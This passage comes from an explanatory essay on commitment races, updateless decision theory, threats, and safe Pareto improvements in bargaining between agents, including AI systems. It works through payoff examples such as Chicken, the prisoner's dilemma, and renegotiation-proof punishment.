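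Kokotajlo illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. The following payoffs make a crash ten times as bad as backing down:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Driver 1 keeps going** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver can still steer. Let a crash be worth −10, swerving −1 and winning 0, and let p be the probability that the other driver has already committed. Committing is then worth −10p. Waiting is worth −1 if it means that the other driver will commit and force this one to swerve. A driver who puts p at 5% therefore commits, since −0.5 is better than −1. If both drivers reason this way, both commit and they crash.

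Learning more before committing could prevent the crash, but it is risky for each driver. A driver who learns that the other has committed will want to swerve, and a rival who foresees this has a strong reason to commit. Kokotajlo therefore counts a driver as "first" if the other learns of their commitment before making one, regardless of which commitment comes earlier in time. The other driver can learn of it through prediction alone, so even thinking about what a rival might do can be a disadvantage.

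Another danger is that unrelenting punishers may disagree about what counts as cheating. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish heavily anyone who bullies them. The first counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ a lot. Suppose two parties divide 100 units, of which party 2 can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains and gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 100 for party 1 and 50 for party 2, so they receive about 67 and 33. If each party insists on the solution that favours it, their demands total about 117 units. Each then sees the other as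 breaking the rules and carries out its punishment.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this will commit sooner than would otherwise be best, because they will be under pressure to be early even though they will want to learn more first. He answers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people by arguing that an AI system, unlike a person, could adopt an irrevocable punishment simply by changing its own code.

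Other replies try to remove the advantage of committing. One commenter suggests that a driver could put on a blindfold, since a commitment can't influence someone who doesn't see it. Kokotajlo answers that refusing to look is much like a commitment. If both drivers wear blindfolds and each expects the other to be looking, they can still crash.

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) made a related suggestion, that an agent avoid simulating the other agent until after making its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal can keep a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

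Yudkowsky proposes giving in only some of the time. Suppose two people can share $10 if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. If one insists on $6 when $5 would be fair, the other accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. The greedy player then averages just under $5 and gains nothing by insisting on more, yet most deals still go through. In Chicken, if the fair result is −0.5 each, a driver who faces a committed opponent should keep going slightly more than 5% of the time, so that the opponent averages just below −0.5.

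If the opponent has committed anyway, a driver who responds in this way averages about −1.45, compared with −1 for swerving. Like any punishment, this response is worthwhile only if it deters enough opponents.

It also depends on a shared idea of what is fair. If each player thinks they deserve $6 of the $10, each will accept the other's demand for $6 only two-thirds of the time, so a third of the deals fail. The player making the demand can likewise adopt a policy of penalizing anyone whose standard of fairness differs from theirs. Kokotajlo agrees that sufficiently sensible agents would probably avoid the worst races, but he isn't confident that people will build AI systems that way. Dai doubts there is a good general solution even in theory. Some researchers instead look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone at least as well off however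 the bargaining goes.

So commitment races give an agent a reason to fear other agents who never relent, but they don't show that it should relent itself. A driver who always swerves gets −1 against any opponent who knows this.

### What an agent gives up by not responding

In 2024 Martín Soto argued that commitment races come from a basic trade-off in updatelessness. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond well when that information matters, but this gives anyone who can influence or predict the information some power over the agent's action. For example, a driver who keeps going only if the other swerves will avoid every crash, but the other driver can win by never swerving.

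For punishment, the trade-off depends on who controls the evidence. Suppose B punishes cheating but will stop after five punishments have failed. If B meets a different would-be cheater each time and they don't act as a group, this policy is a sensible way to learn whether punishing works, because none of them gains by enduring a punishment so that later strangers can cheat freely.

Now suppose B faces the same A throughout. With the payoffs above, A can cheat five times, losing 2 each time, for a total of 10. B then gives up, and A gains 3 in every later round, so after four of those rounds A is ahead overall. If B never gives up, A can't exploit it this way, but B will go on punishing an A that really can't be deterred. B has to rely on its prior for how likely each kind of opponent is.

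Soto argues that no single rule about what to respond to works for every agent regardless of its beliefs. An agent could learn everything before deciding which facts to use, but others can manipulate that decision too if it depends on the facts, and if it doesn't, the agent is relying on its prior. Two updateless agents with different priors may end up in conflict even though each follows a policy that looked excellent in advance. Soto gives a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent AI systems would agree on how updateless to be and so cooperate without racing.

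Yudkowsky objected that this misdescribes updatelessness. An updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, he said, because it responds to each fact it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the trade-off is about whether to let one's actions depend on a fact, not whether to know it. An updateless agent can therefore know that its opponent has cheated and still punish. But this correction doesn't help two agents whose priors lead them to incompatible policies.

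### Priors that never let go

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a problem for updateless decision theory (UDT) that arises even without an opponent. Suppose the predictor in the coin bet comes back every week to ask for another $100, always about the same toss. If paying was right the first time, the calculation is the same every week, so the agent pays forever for the sake of a possibility it has long known to be unreal.

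The problem gets worse with a broad prior, which an agent needs to learn about an unfamiliar world. Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance to a world ruled by lizards, who reward agents that respond to new information as ordinary decision theory recommends. On Earth, an updateless agent with this prior may refuse the coin bet to please the lizards, even after it has established that it isn't in their world.

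Punishment would be just as vulnerable. If the prior gives a 1% chance to a world whose rulers pay 1,000 to anyone who would forgive cheaters on Earth, forgiving is worth 10 in expectation, which is more than the loss of 3 that punishment would deter. So the claim that updateless agents punish assumes that their priors include no such rewards for forgiving.

A defender of the theory can say that the agent departs from ordinary good behaviour only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason that is good according to the prior may not actually be good. We are often unsure which prior we endorse, and we want an AI system acting for us to keep learning about that instead of locking in its first guess.

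The defender can also warn that an agent that sometimes updates will want to rewrite itself so that it never does. In 2024, though, Demski knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would keep their own decision rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results on when several versions of updateless decision theory would keep theirs. But an agent that reliably keeps its decision rule can still have started with a bad prior.

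### Revising a policy after discovering a new possibility

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose a compromise. Their agent doesn't update on ordinary evidence. But when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of, it asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of that possibility, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. One of the proposal's originators notes in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the agent may also revise its prior after thinking harder about how to set priors.

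In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who can predict her policy. She gets -1 if she is forced to swerve, -10 if they crash, and 0 if only the other driver swerves. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that Alice will keep going whatever it does. Alice hasn't thought of any other kind of opponent, so she adopts that policy and expects to get 0.

Then the other driver keeps going, and it occurs to her that some drivers are "crazy" and never swerve. If she should have given such drivers a probability of p from the start, her policy was worth −10p, and a policy of swerving when the other keeps going was worth −1. She now swerves if p = 1/2 but keeps going if p = 1/20. The other driver's behavior only leads her to include a possibility that her first prior left out. Unlike an ordinary agent, she doesn't also raise p because of it.

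A closed-minded Alice would ignore the discovery and crash into every crazy driver. But a normal driver can exploit the open-minded Alice with p = 1/2 by pretending to be crazy. The driver keeps going, and Alice becomes aware that crazy drivers exist and swerves. She gets −1, while a closed-minded Alice would have gotten 0 against the same opponent. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always have both the best policy under its revised prior and complete protection from this trick, and they prefer the best policy.

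In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo argues that this brings the race back, because agents will compete to behave in ways that others haven't imagined so as to change the others' priors. The proposers reply that Alice does no worse than if she had known about crazy drivers from the beginning. She would still have swerved, and normal drivers would still have taken advantage of it.

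Both claims are correct. Being open-minded doesn't make Alice worse off than a fully informed agent, but a fully informed agent can be bullied too. How much an opponent gains depends on whether punishment still deters enough people under the revised prior. Suppose B discovers that some people cheat regardless. With the payoffs above, B will relent if it concludes that it should have expected punishment to deter only a fifth of would-be cheaters, but it will keep punishing if it should have expected three-fifths.

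Open-mindedness works much better for false alarms. Suppose two players agree on permanent punishment without imagining that a signal could be wrong. After the first report, they realize that false alarms happen 5% of the time, and they switch to the one-round punishment they should have chosen. A player can't exploit this by cheating to prompt the discovery, because cheating is still worth only 1.85, compared with 1.91 for cooperating.

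### Ignoring threats

Some writers conclude more simply that an agent should never give in to threats. In 1984 Derek Parfit distinguished threats from warnings. Suppose I say I will do X unless you do Y. That is a threat if my doing X would be worse for both of us, and a warning if it would be worse for you but not for me. A lender who says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is giving a warning, since the lender would rather have the house than an unpaid loan.

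Parfit imagines people who can't deceive each other about their dispositions. Someone known to carry out threats could then enslave the rest by threatening to destroy everyone. Threatening someone known to ignore threats gains nothing, and carrying out the threat would hurt the person who made it. This protection can still fail. In Parfit's story, the slave-owner demands a coconut, forgetting that the slave now ignores threats. The slave refuses, and the slave-owner's bomb kills them both.

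Ignoring threats would also undermine some of the punishments that sustain cooperation, but not all of them. In the one-round penance, the injured player earns 3 instead of 2 by punishing, so announcing the penance is a warning. But the random play that supports turn-taking in stone-scissors-paper is worse for both players than going back to taking turns, so it is a threat under Parfit's definition. Players who ignored it would cheat whenever they were due to lose, and both would be left with 1/3. Like renegotiation, ignoring threats undermines punishments that hurt everyone.

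A player who ignores B's threat to punish is also the A that worried Dai, who cheats regardless. One might hope to separate A from the victim of extortion by looking at the payoffs, but that doesn't work. The next table gives the payoff of the person who receives the threat first:

| | "Pay me 3, or I will hurt us both" | "Don't take 3 from me, or I will hurt us both" |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |
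| Disobeys, threat not carried out | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| Disobeys, threat carried out | −5, −1 | −2, −4 |

The second column is the first with 3 added to each of the threatened person's payoffs and 3 subtracted from each of the threatener's. Adding a constant to someone's payoffs doesn't change what they should do, so the two games are strategically the same. They differ only in who starts with the 3 units. An agent that looks only at the payoffs must either resist both threats or give in to both.

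The rule therefore needs a starting point for judging threats, and prior agreement can serve as one. An agent could respect a threat if the agent does better when everyone is subject to it than when no one is, and ignore the threat otherwise. This test gives the right answer in many cases. The stone-scissors-paper players average about 1/2 each with the threat of random play and 1/3 without it, so they respect it. The victim of extortion gets −3 with the threat and 0 without it, so the victim ignores it. In the dial game, the threat of a round at 100 degrees keeps everyone at 99, and without it they would set their dials to 30. A hundred players who followed this rule would all ignore the threat and turn their dials down.

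The test has an awkward result in Hanson's case. A gets 0 with B's threat and 3 without it, so A has no reason of its own to respect the threat. A does have a reason if B refuses to deal with people it can't deter. If an honest deal is worth 1 to A, then A gets 1 by respecting the threat and 0 by ignoring it. But when B can't avoid A, as when A is a thief, A can use the test to treat B's defence of its property as extortion unless they already agree on who owns what.

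The same problem remains for Kokotajlo's two AI systems. Party 1 takes the 67–33 split as its starting point, and party 2 takes 50–50. Each can sincerely refuse to give in to the other's threats, and they still go to war.

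## The view that a well-chosen policy would include some renegotiation

The two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example went to war because each had committed itself without planning for a clash with the other's commitment. A policy can cover such a clash, because an agent choosing its policy in advance can decide which offers to renegotiate it will accept. Some deals would spare both players a loss without giving anyone a new reason to cheat, and an agent does better with a policy that accepts those deals than with one that refuses every offer.

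### Safe Pareto improvements

Suppose two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that turns out to contain oil. In this example from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. The commission can send the army to claim the desert, or keep the army at home to defend existing territory. If both claim the desert, they fight a devastating war:

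| | Bobbesia claims | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland claims** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country could also do without an army and send only its leader to claim the desert. No commission would choose this on its own, because a country without an army gets −5 against a country with one. But if neither country has an army, the payoffs are the same as in the table, except that conflicting claims give each country 1 instead of leading to war.

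The parliaments can therefore instruct both commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same game with different labels, so they should play it the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, the leaders now clash instead, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In all other cases the payoffs are unchanged. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, because otherwise a country could send its army against a neighbour that had none.

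A safe Pareto improvement is a change to all the players' instructions that leaves nobody worse off, however play would have gone without it. The parliaments therefore don't need to know how likely war was. If each commission would have claimed the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. To know that the change is safe, the parliaments only have to assume that the commissions avoid options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs.

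Safe Pareto improvements help when players can't agree on what would happen by default. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of two drivers in Chicken who might toss a coin to decide who swerves. If each driver expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will accept the coin toss. They would not need to agree on whose expectation is right to accept a safe Pareto improvement.

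It does require everyone to keep acting as if the bad outcome were still bad. If the commissions knew that a clash was harmless and acted on their countries' real payoffs, both would claim the desert every time. A country that would otherwise have got 2 would then get only 1, and the change would no longer be safe.

### Programs that look for a better outcome

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether players who do have beliefs about each other would choose such improvements individually. Their players submit programs that can read each other. In their Scheduling Game, two people each have an AI assistant choose a time for a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot:

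| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots, so no meeting | 0 | 0 |

If each player believes that the other's program will probably give way to one that always insists, both will submit programs that always insist on their own favourite slot, and they will never meet. Repeated games carry the same risk because they have so many equilibria. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that each player may pick an equilibrium slightly better for that player, and the resulting combination of strategies may not be an equilibrium.

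A renegotiation program adds a few steps to the program that a player would otherwise have submitted, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the default program:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it does what its default program would do against that opponent.
2. If so, it computes the default outcome, meaning what the two default programs would do against each other.
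3. It looks up the outcome that each program proposes instead. A proposal has to be at least as good for both players as the default outcome.
4. If the two proposals are the same, it plays its part in the proposed outcome. Otherwise it plays its part in the default outcome.

If both programs propose slot 3 whenever their defaults choose different slots, the players meet in slot 3 and get 1 each instead of 0.

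A player can adopt such a program without first arranging it with the other player. If the other program doesn't renegotiate or proposes something else, this one acts as its default would have. If the proposals match, both players do at least as well as before. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no player expects to lose by renegotiating, provided that nobody treats a program worse because it is willing to renegotiate. This shows only that renegotiating does no harm, so they also assume that indifferent players will choose to renegotiate.

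### The least that each player can secure

The two proposals still have to match. If player 1 proposes slot 1 and player 2 proposes slot 2, they have the same problem as before. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this by letting each program propose a set of outcomes. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both players. If the sets don't overlap, the default outcome stands. The players have to use the same selection rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because they can adjust their sets to get the same result under any of them.

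Each set can also depend on how the other program chooses its own set, hence the name conditional set-valued renegotiation. Suppose player 1 always includes slot 3 as a fallback. Against some opponents, this turns a failed meeting into a payoff of 1. But another opponent might otherwise have agreed to a lottery worth 2 to player 1 and 0.7 to player 2, and the selection rule might now pick slot 3 instead. So player 1 does better to include slot 3 only against opponents it would otherwise reach no agreement with.

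The guarantee relies on efficient outcomes, those that nobody can improve for one player without making them worse for another. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game this is 1 for both, since player 1 gets 1 in slot 2 and player 2 gets 1 in slot 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players lose nothing by adding certain outcomes to their sets. These outcomes raise the other player's payoff to that player's minimum if it would have been lower, and otherwise leave it unchanged. If both players add them, both are sure to get at least their minimum, so in effect failing to agree leaves neither player worse off than giving in completely would have.

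Macé and others explain in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* why a player wouldn't offer the other player more. If Alice's set also included outcomes better for Bob, Bob would have a reason to drop the outcomes Alice likes best from his own set and hold out for the ones better for him.

So the players may get only the minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this can happen even if the programs renegotiate many times and must improve on the previous outcome each time. If each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, both make only tiny concessions, and they end up barely above the minimum.

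This guarantee has little effect on the punishments that support cooperation in repeated games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player's worst efficient outcome is to cooperate forever against a defector, which gives −1 per round. Permanent mutual defection already gives both players more than that. In the modified stone-scissors-paper game, a player's worst efficient outcome is to lose every round, which gives 0, and permanent random play already gives both players more. The guarantee alone therefore doesn't require anyone to cancel either punishment.

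### Whether willingness to renegotiate invites worse treatment

DiGiovanni and colleagues mainly assume that players are certain about what happens if two programs fail to renegotiate. Each player believes the other's program will then respond to their renegotiation program just as it would have responded to that program's default. The wider sets also require the assumption that the other player won't withdraw any offer because of the additions.

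This view is plausible in the Scheduling Game, because nobody wants the meeting to fail and player 2 gains nothing by being harsher to a player 1 who would accept slot 3 as a last resort.

A fallback can still change what players initially demand. In the earlier game of Chicken, a crash is worth −10 to each driver, swerving alone is worth −1, and both get −0.5 if both swerve. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver keeps going about 5% of the time and averages about −0.53. The lowest efficient payoff is −1 for each driver, so a fallback that guarantees this payoff would replace every crash with an outcome worth −1 to both. A driver who keeps going would then get −1 if the other also keeps going, the same as by swerving, and 0 instead of −0.5 if the other swerves. Since each driver never does worse by keeping going and does better if the other swerves, both keep going and get −1 each, which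 is less than they averaged without the fallback.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, compares this danger in a research agenda to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The group concedes that the set-valued program needs reworking because the program's unconditional offer of a fallback "invites exploitation". An opponent who will receive the fallback anyway has little to lose by bargaining harder. The group proposes offering the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder because of it.

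That requires a test of whether a player is bargaining harder, and the Center on Long-Term Risk considers two. Participation independence means a player makes the same demands whether or not the other player takes part in the renegotiation. Foreknowledge independence means a player makes the same demands as if they had known beforehand that the other would not take part. A player who demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if they had expected no renegotiation, passes the first test and fails the second. Which test players should insist on is an open question.

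Deliberate punishment shows why the difference matters. In Hanson's case, A gains 3 by cheating B and B loses 3, and punishing A lowers A's payoff by 5 and B's by 1. Let both submit renegotiation programs that replace "A cheats and B punishes" with "A cheats and B relents". This improves the outcome for both, from −2 to 3 for A and from −4 to −3 for B. Now let f be the share of B's that use such a program, while the rest punish. If A can't tell them apart, A's expected payoff from cheating is

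3f − 2(1 − f) = 5f − 2,

which is above 0 when f is more than 0.4. If fewer than 40% of B's forgive, A is honest with all of them. If more do, A cheats all of them. A's program passes the test of participation independence, since it cheats every B alike. It fails the test of foreknowledge independence, because A would not have cheated if A had expected punishment.

If B takes A's behaviour as given, it still does better by forgiving, since −3 is better than −4. So the theorem holds, but it leaves out the effect of B's policy on A's behaviour, which deterrence depends on. Macé and others state in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that the result requires players either to believe their own commitment is negligible evidence about what others will commit to, or to ignore such evidence when they choose. An updateless B that thinks A can predict its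 policy does neither. It counts the cases in which its willingness to forgive would lead A to cheat, so it can't rely on the theorem.

### A rule for accepting deals

A punishment deters cheating through what it leaves the cheater afterwards. Suppose a player gets c in the round of the breach. From the next round on, the player averages p under the agreed punishment, or d under a deal that replaces it. Cheating is then worth

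- (1 − δ)c + δp if the punishment goes ahead
- (1 − δ)c + δd if the players accept the deal.

If d is no higher than p, the deal can't make cheating more attractive, whatever c and δ are. This suggests that an agent could write a rule into its policy to accept a deal only if it leaves the defector no better off than the punishment would.

In Hanson's case, simple forgiveness fails this test because it leaves A with 3 instead of −2. But suppose A gives back the 3 units and pays B another 2. A then ends up with −2, the same as if B had punished A, and B gets 2 instead of −4. B can accept such a settlement every time without encouraging anyone to cheat.

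DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs follow the same rule when the default outcome gives the other player at least the guaranteed minimum, because the outcomes the programs add then leave that player exactly as well off as the default would. The programs break the rule when a punishment would push the other player below the minimum, as the crash does in Chicken.

The cheater also has to agree to the deal and won't take less than the punishment would leave them. So the cheater must get almost exactly p, and the punisher keeps nearly everything the deal saves. If the cheater is just as strict and accepts only deals that leave the punisher no better off, the two reach no deal and the punishment goes ahead.

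A punisher who knows c and δ can afford to be more generous. If honest play is worth v, any deal with

(1 − δ)c + δd ≤ v

still makes cheating unprofitable. The players in Miller and Watson's model split the savings equally in this way. The cheater ends up with 1 instead of 0.9, which is still far too little to make cheating worthwhile.

Either version protects B only if would-be cheaters know its terms. Someone who knows only that B sometimes settles may hope for a lenient deal and cheat. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly worries that agents may base their demands on a crude fact about an opponent, such as whether it renegotiates at all, instead of on its exact policy.

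### Testing the rule on the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the players agree to answer any defection with five rounds of mutual defection and then return to cooperation. With δ = 0.9, this punishment is worth 2 × 0.9⁵ = 1.181 to each player when it begins. Returning to cooperation at once is worth 2 to each, so the rule forbids the punishment.

Now let the cheater propose a penance instead, in which the cheater cooperates for n rounds while the injured player defects. At its start, the penance is worth

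- 3 × 0.9ⁿ − 1 to the cheater
- 3 − 0.9ⁿ to the injured player.

A three-round penance is worth 1.187 to the cheater, 0.006 more than the punishment, and 2.271 to the injured player. The cheater's gain is enough reason to accept the penance but far too small to matter for deterrence, because cheating is still worth only 1.37, compared with 2 for honest play. A cheater who agrees and then defects during the penance gets 0 for that round and faces the five rounds of mutual defection after all, which is worth 1.06.

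Even permanent mutual defection has a substitute of this kind. Ten rounds of penance leave the cheater with 0.05 instead of 0, and the injured player with 2.65.

The injured player would not trade either penance for immediate forgiveness, since forgiveness is worth only 2. So a policy that threatens mutual defection but accepts a harsh enough penance leads to the same kind of punishment that Farrell and Maskin found to survive renegotiation. The players could have agreed on the penance from the start, without any special commitment to their plan.

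### Testing the rule on stone-scissors-paper

The players take turns winning, and one of them cheats when due to lose. The agreed punishment is six rounds of random play, after which they take turns again and the cheater loses first. With δ = 0.9, this plan is worth 0.408 to the cheater and 0.436 to the other player. They could share a total of 1, so the punishment wastes about 0.16.

If the players can pay each other, the cheater can buy off the six rounds with a single payment of 0.65. They then go straight back to taking turns, with the cheater losing first. This is worth

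- 0.474 − 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.409 to the cheater
- 0.526 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.591 to the injured player.

The deal meets the rule to within 0.001 and spares the injured player the entire loss that punishing would cause. A cheater who won't pay faces the six rounds of punishment.

Without money, the cheater has to compensate the injured player by losing extra rounds. In one schedule that works, the cheater loses the first two rounds and the players then alternate, except that the cheater loses an extra time in round 11. This too is worth 0.408 to the cheater, and it is worth 0.592 to the injured player.

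But it is harder to enforce. At the start of the schedule, the cheater can cheat again and win a round they were supposed to lose. If another six rounds of random play followed, this second breach would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.408 = 0.467, more than the 0.408 from keeping the deal. So the injured player has to threaten something harsher. Permanent random play is enough, because it lowers the value of the second breach to 0.4.

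Without payments, the only further deal that meets the rule is permanent random play itself, so after a second breach the injured player has to refuse every offer. A deal that meets the rule must leave the cheater with 1/3. In its first round, the cheater can always depart from the deal, get c for that round and average at least 1/3 afterwards. The cheater will therefore keep to the deal only if c is no more than 1/3, which requires the injured player to pick each option equally often. In that case both players average 1/3 for the round, and the rest of the deal is again worth 1/3 to the cheater, so the same argument applies to every later round.

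### In which games somebody has to refuse

Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 gives conditions under which a policy doesn't need such refusals. When those conditions hold, as in the prisoner's dilemma, patient players can punish a cheater without the punisher losing anything. The acceptance rule achieves this, and ordinary players can follow it as well as updateless ones can.

When the conditions fail, every subgame-perfect equilibrium that supports the agreement contains a point at which both players would rather switch to another part of the plan. The agreement collapses unless at least one of them refuses to switch. In the stone-scissors-paper game, this is true of any agreement that gives the players more than 1/3 each. It is also true of any agreement between two firms that compete on quantity if one firm gets less than 1/9 of the joint profit.

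Accepting deals can make these refusals rarer. After a first breach, the stone-scissors-paper players settle and waste nothing. But the cheater settles on those terms only because the injured player would otherwise carry out a punishment that hurts them both. A cheater who expected the injured player to relent would offer nothing.

### When nobody knows who cheated

A punisher who profits from a settlement has a motive to make false accusations. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 2.27 from the other's three-round penance but only 2 from ordinary cooperation. This motive does no harm while both players can see each other's choices. But suppose they see only the public signal that wrongly indicates cheating in 5% of cooperative rounds and never identifies the cheater. Either player might then be the defector, so the rule lets neither gain from cancelling a punishment.

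Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that players sell an outsider the right to whatever they save by avoiding bad outcomes. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 from a crash, and any other outcome gives the two drivers a total of 6. The drivers commit to avoid the crash and to pay the outsider 24 whenever they would have crashed, so each still ends up with −9 in that case. If the outsider expects each driver to keep going a sixth of the time, this right is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The drivers sell it before they play and split the price.

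The same idea would work for false alarms. Instead of defecting for a round after each report, the two players could each pay an outsider 1.2 in the next round and go on cooperating. Cheating gains a player 1 and raises the chance of a report from 5% to 100%, which adds

0.95 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.026

to the player's expected fines, so cheating doesn't pay. (The players can see whether somebody has paid, so they can threaten to end cooperation if anyone refuses.) Honest players expect to lose 0.054 per round in fines, and an outsider who expects them to be honest will pay each of them exactly that much in advance. Both players then average 2, compared with 1.95 for the best punishment by mutual defection. Renegotiation is no longer a threat either, because a fine only moves money from the players to the outsider, who would lose by cancelling it.

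But the outsider gains from every report. A bribe of 0.03 would be enough to make a player cheat, and the outsider would collect 2.4 in fines after the report. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the outsider's only contact with the players is buying the right.
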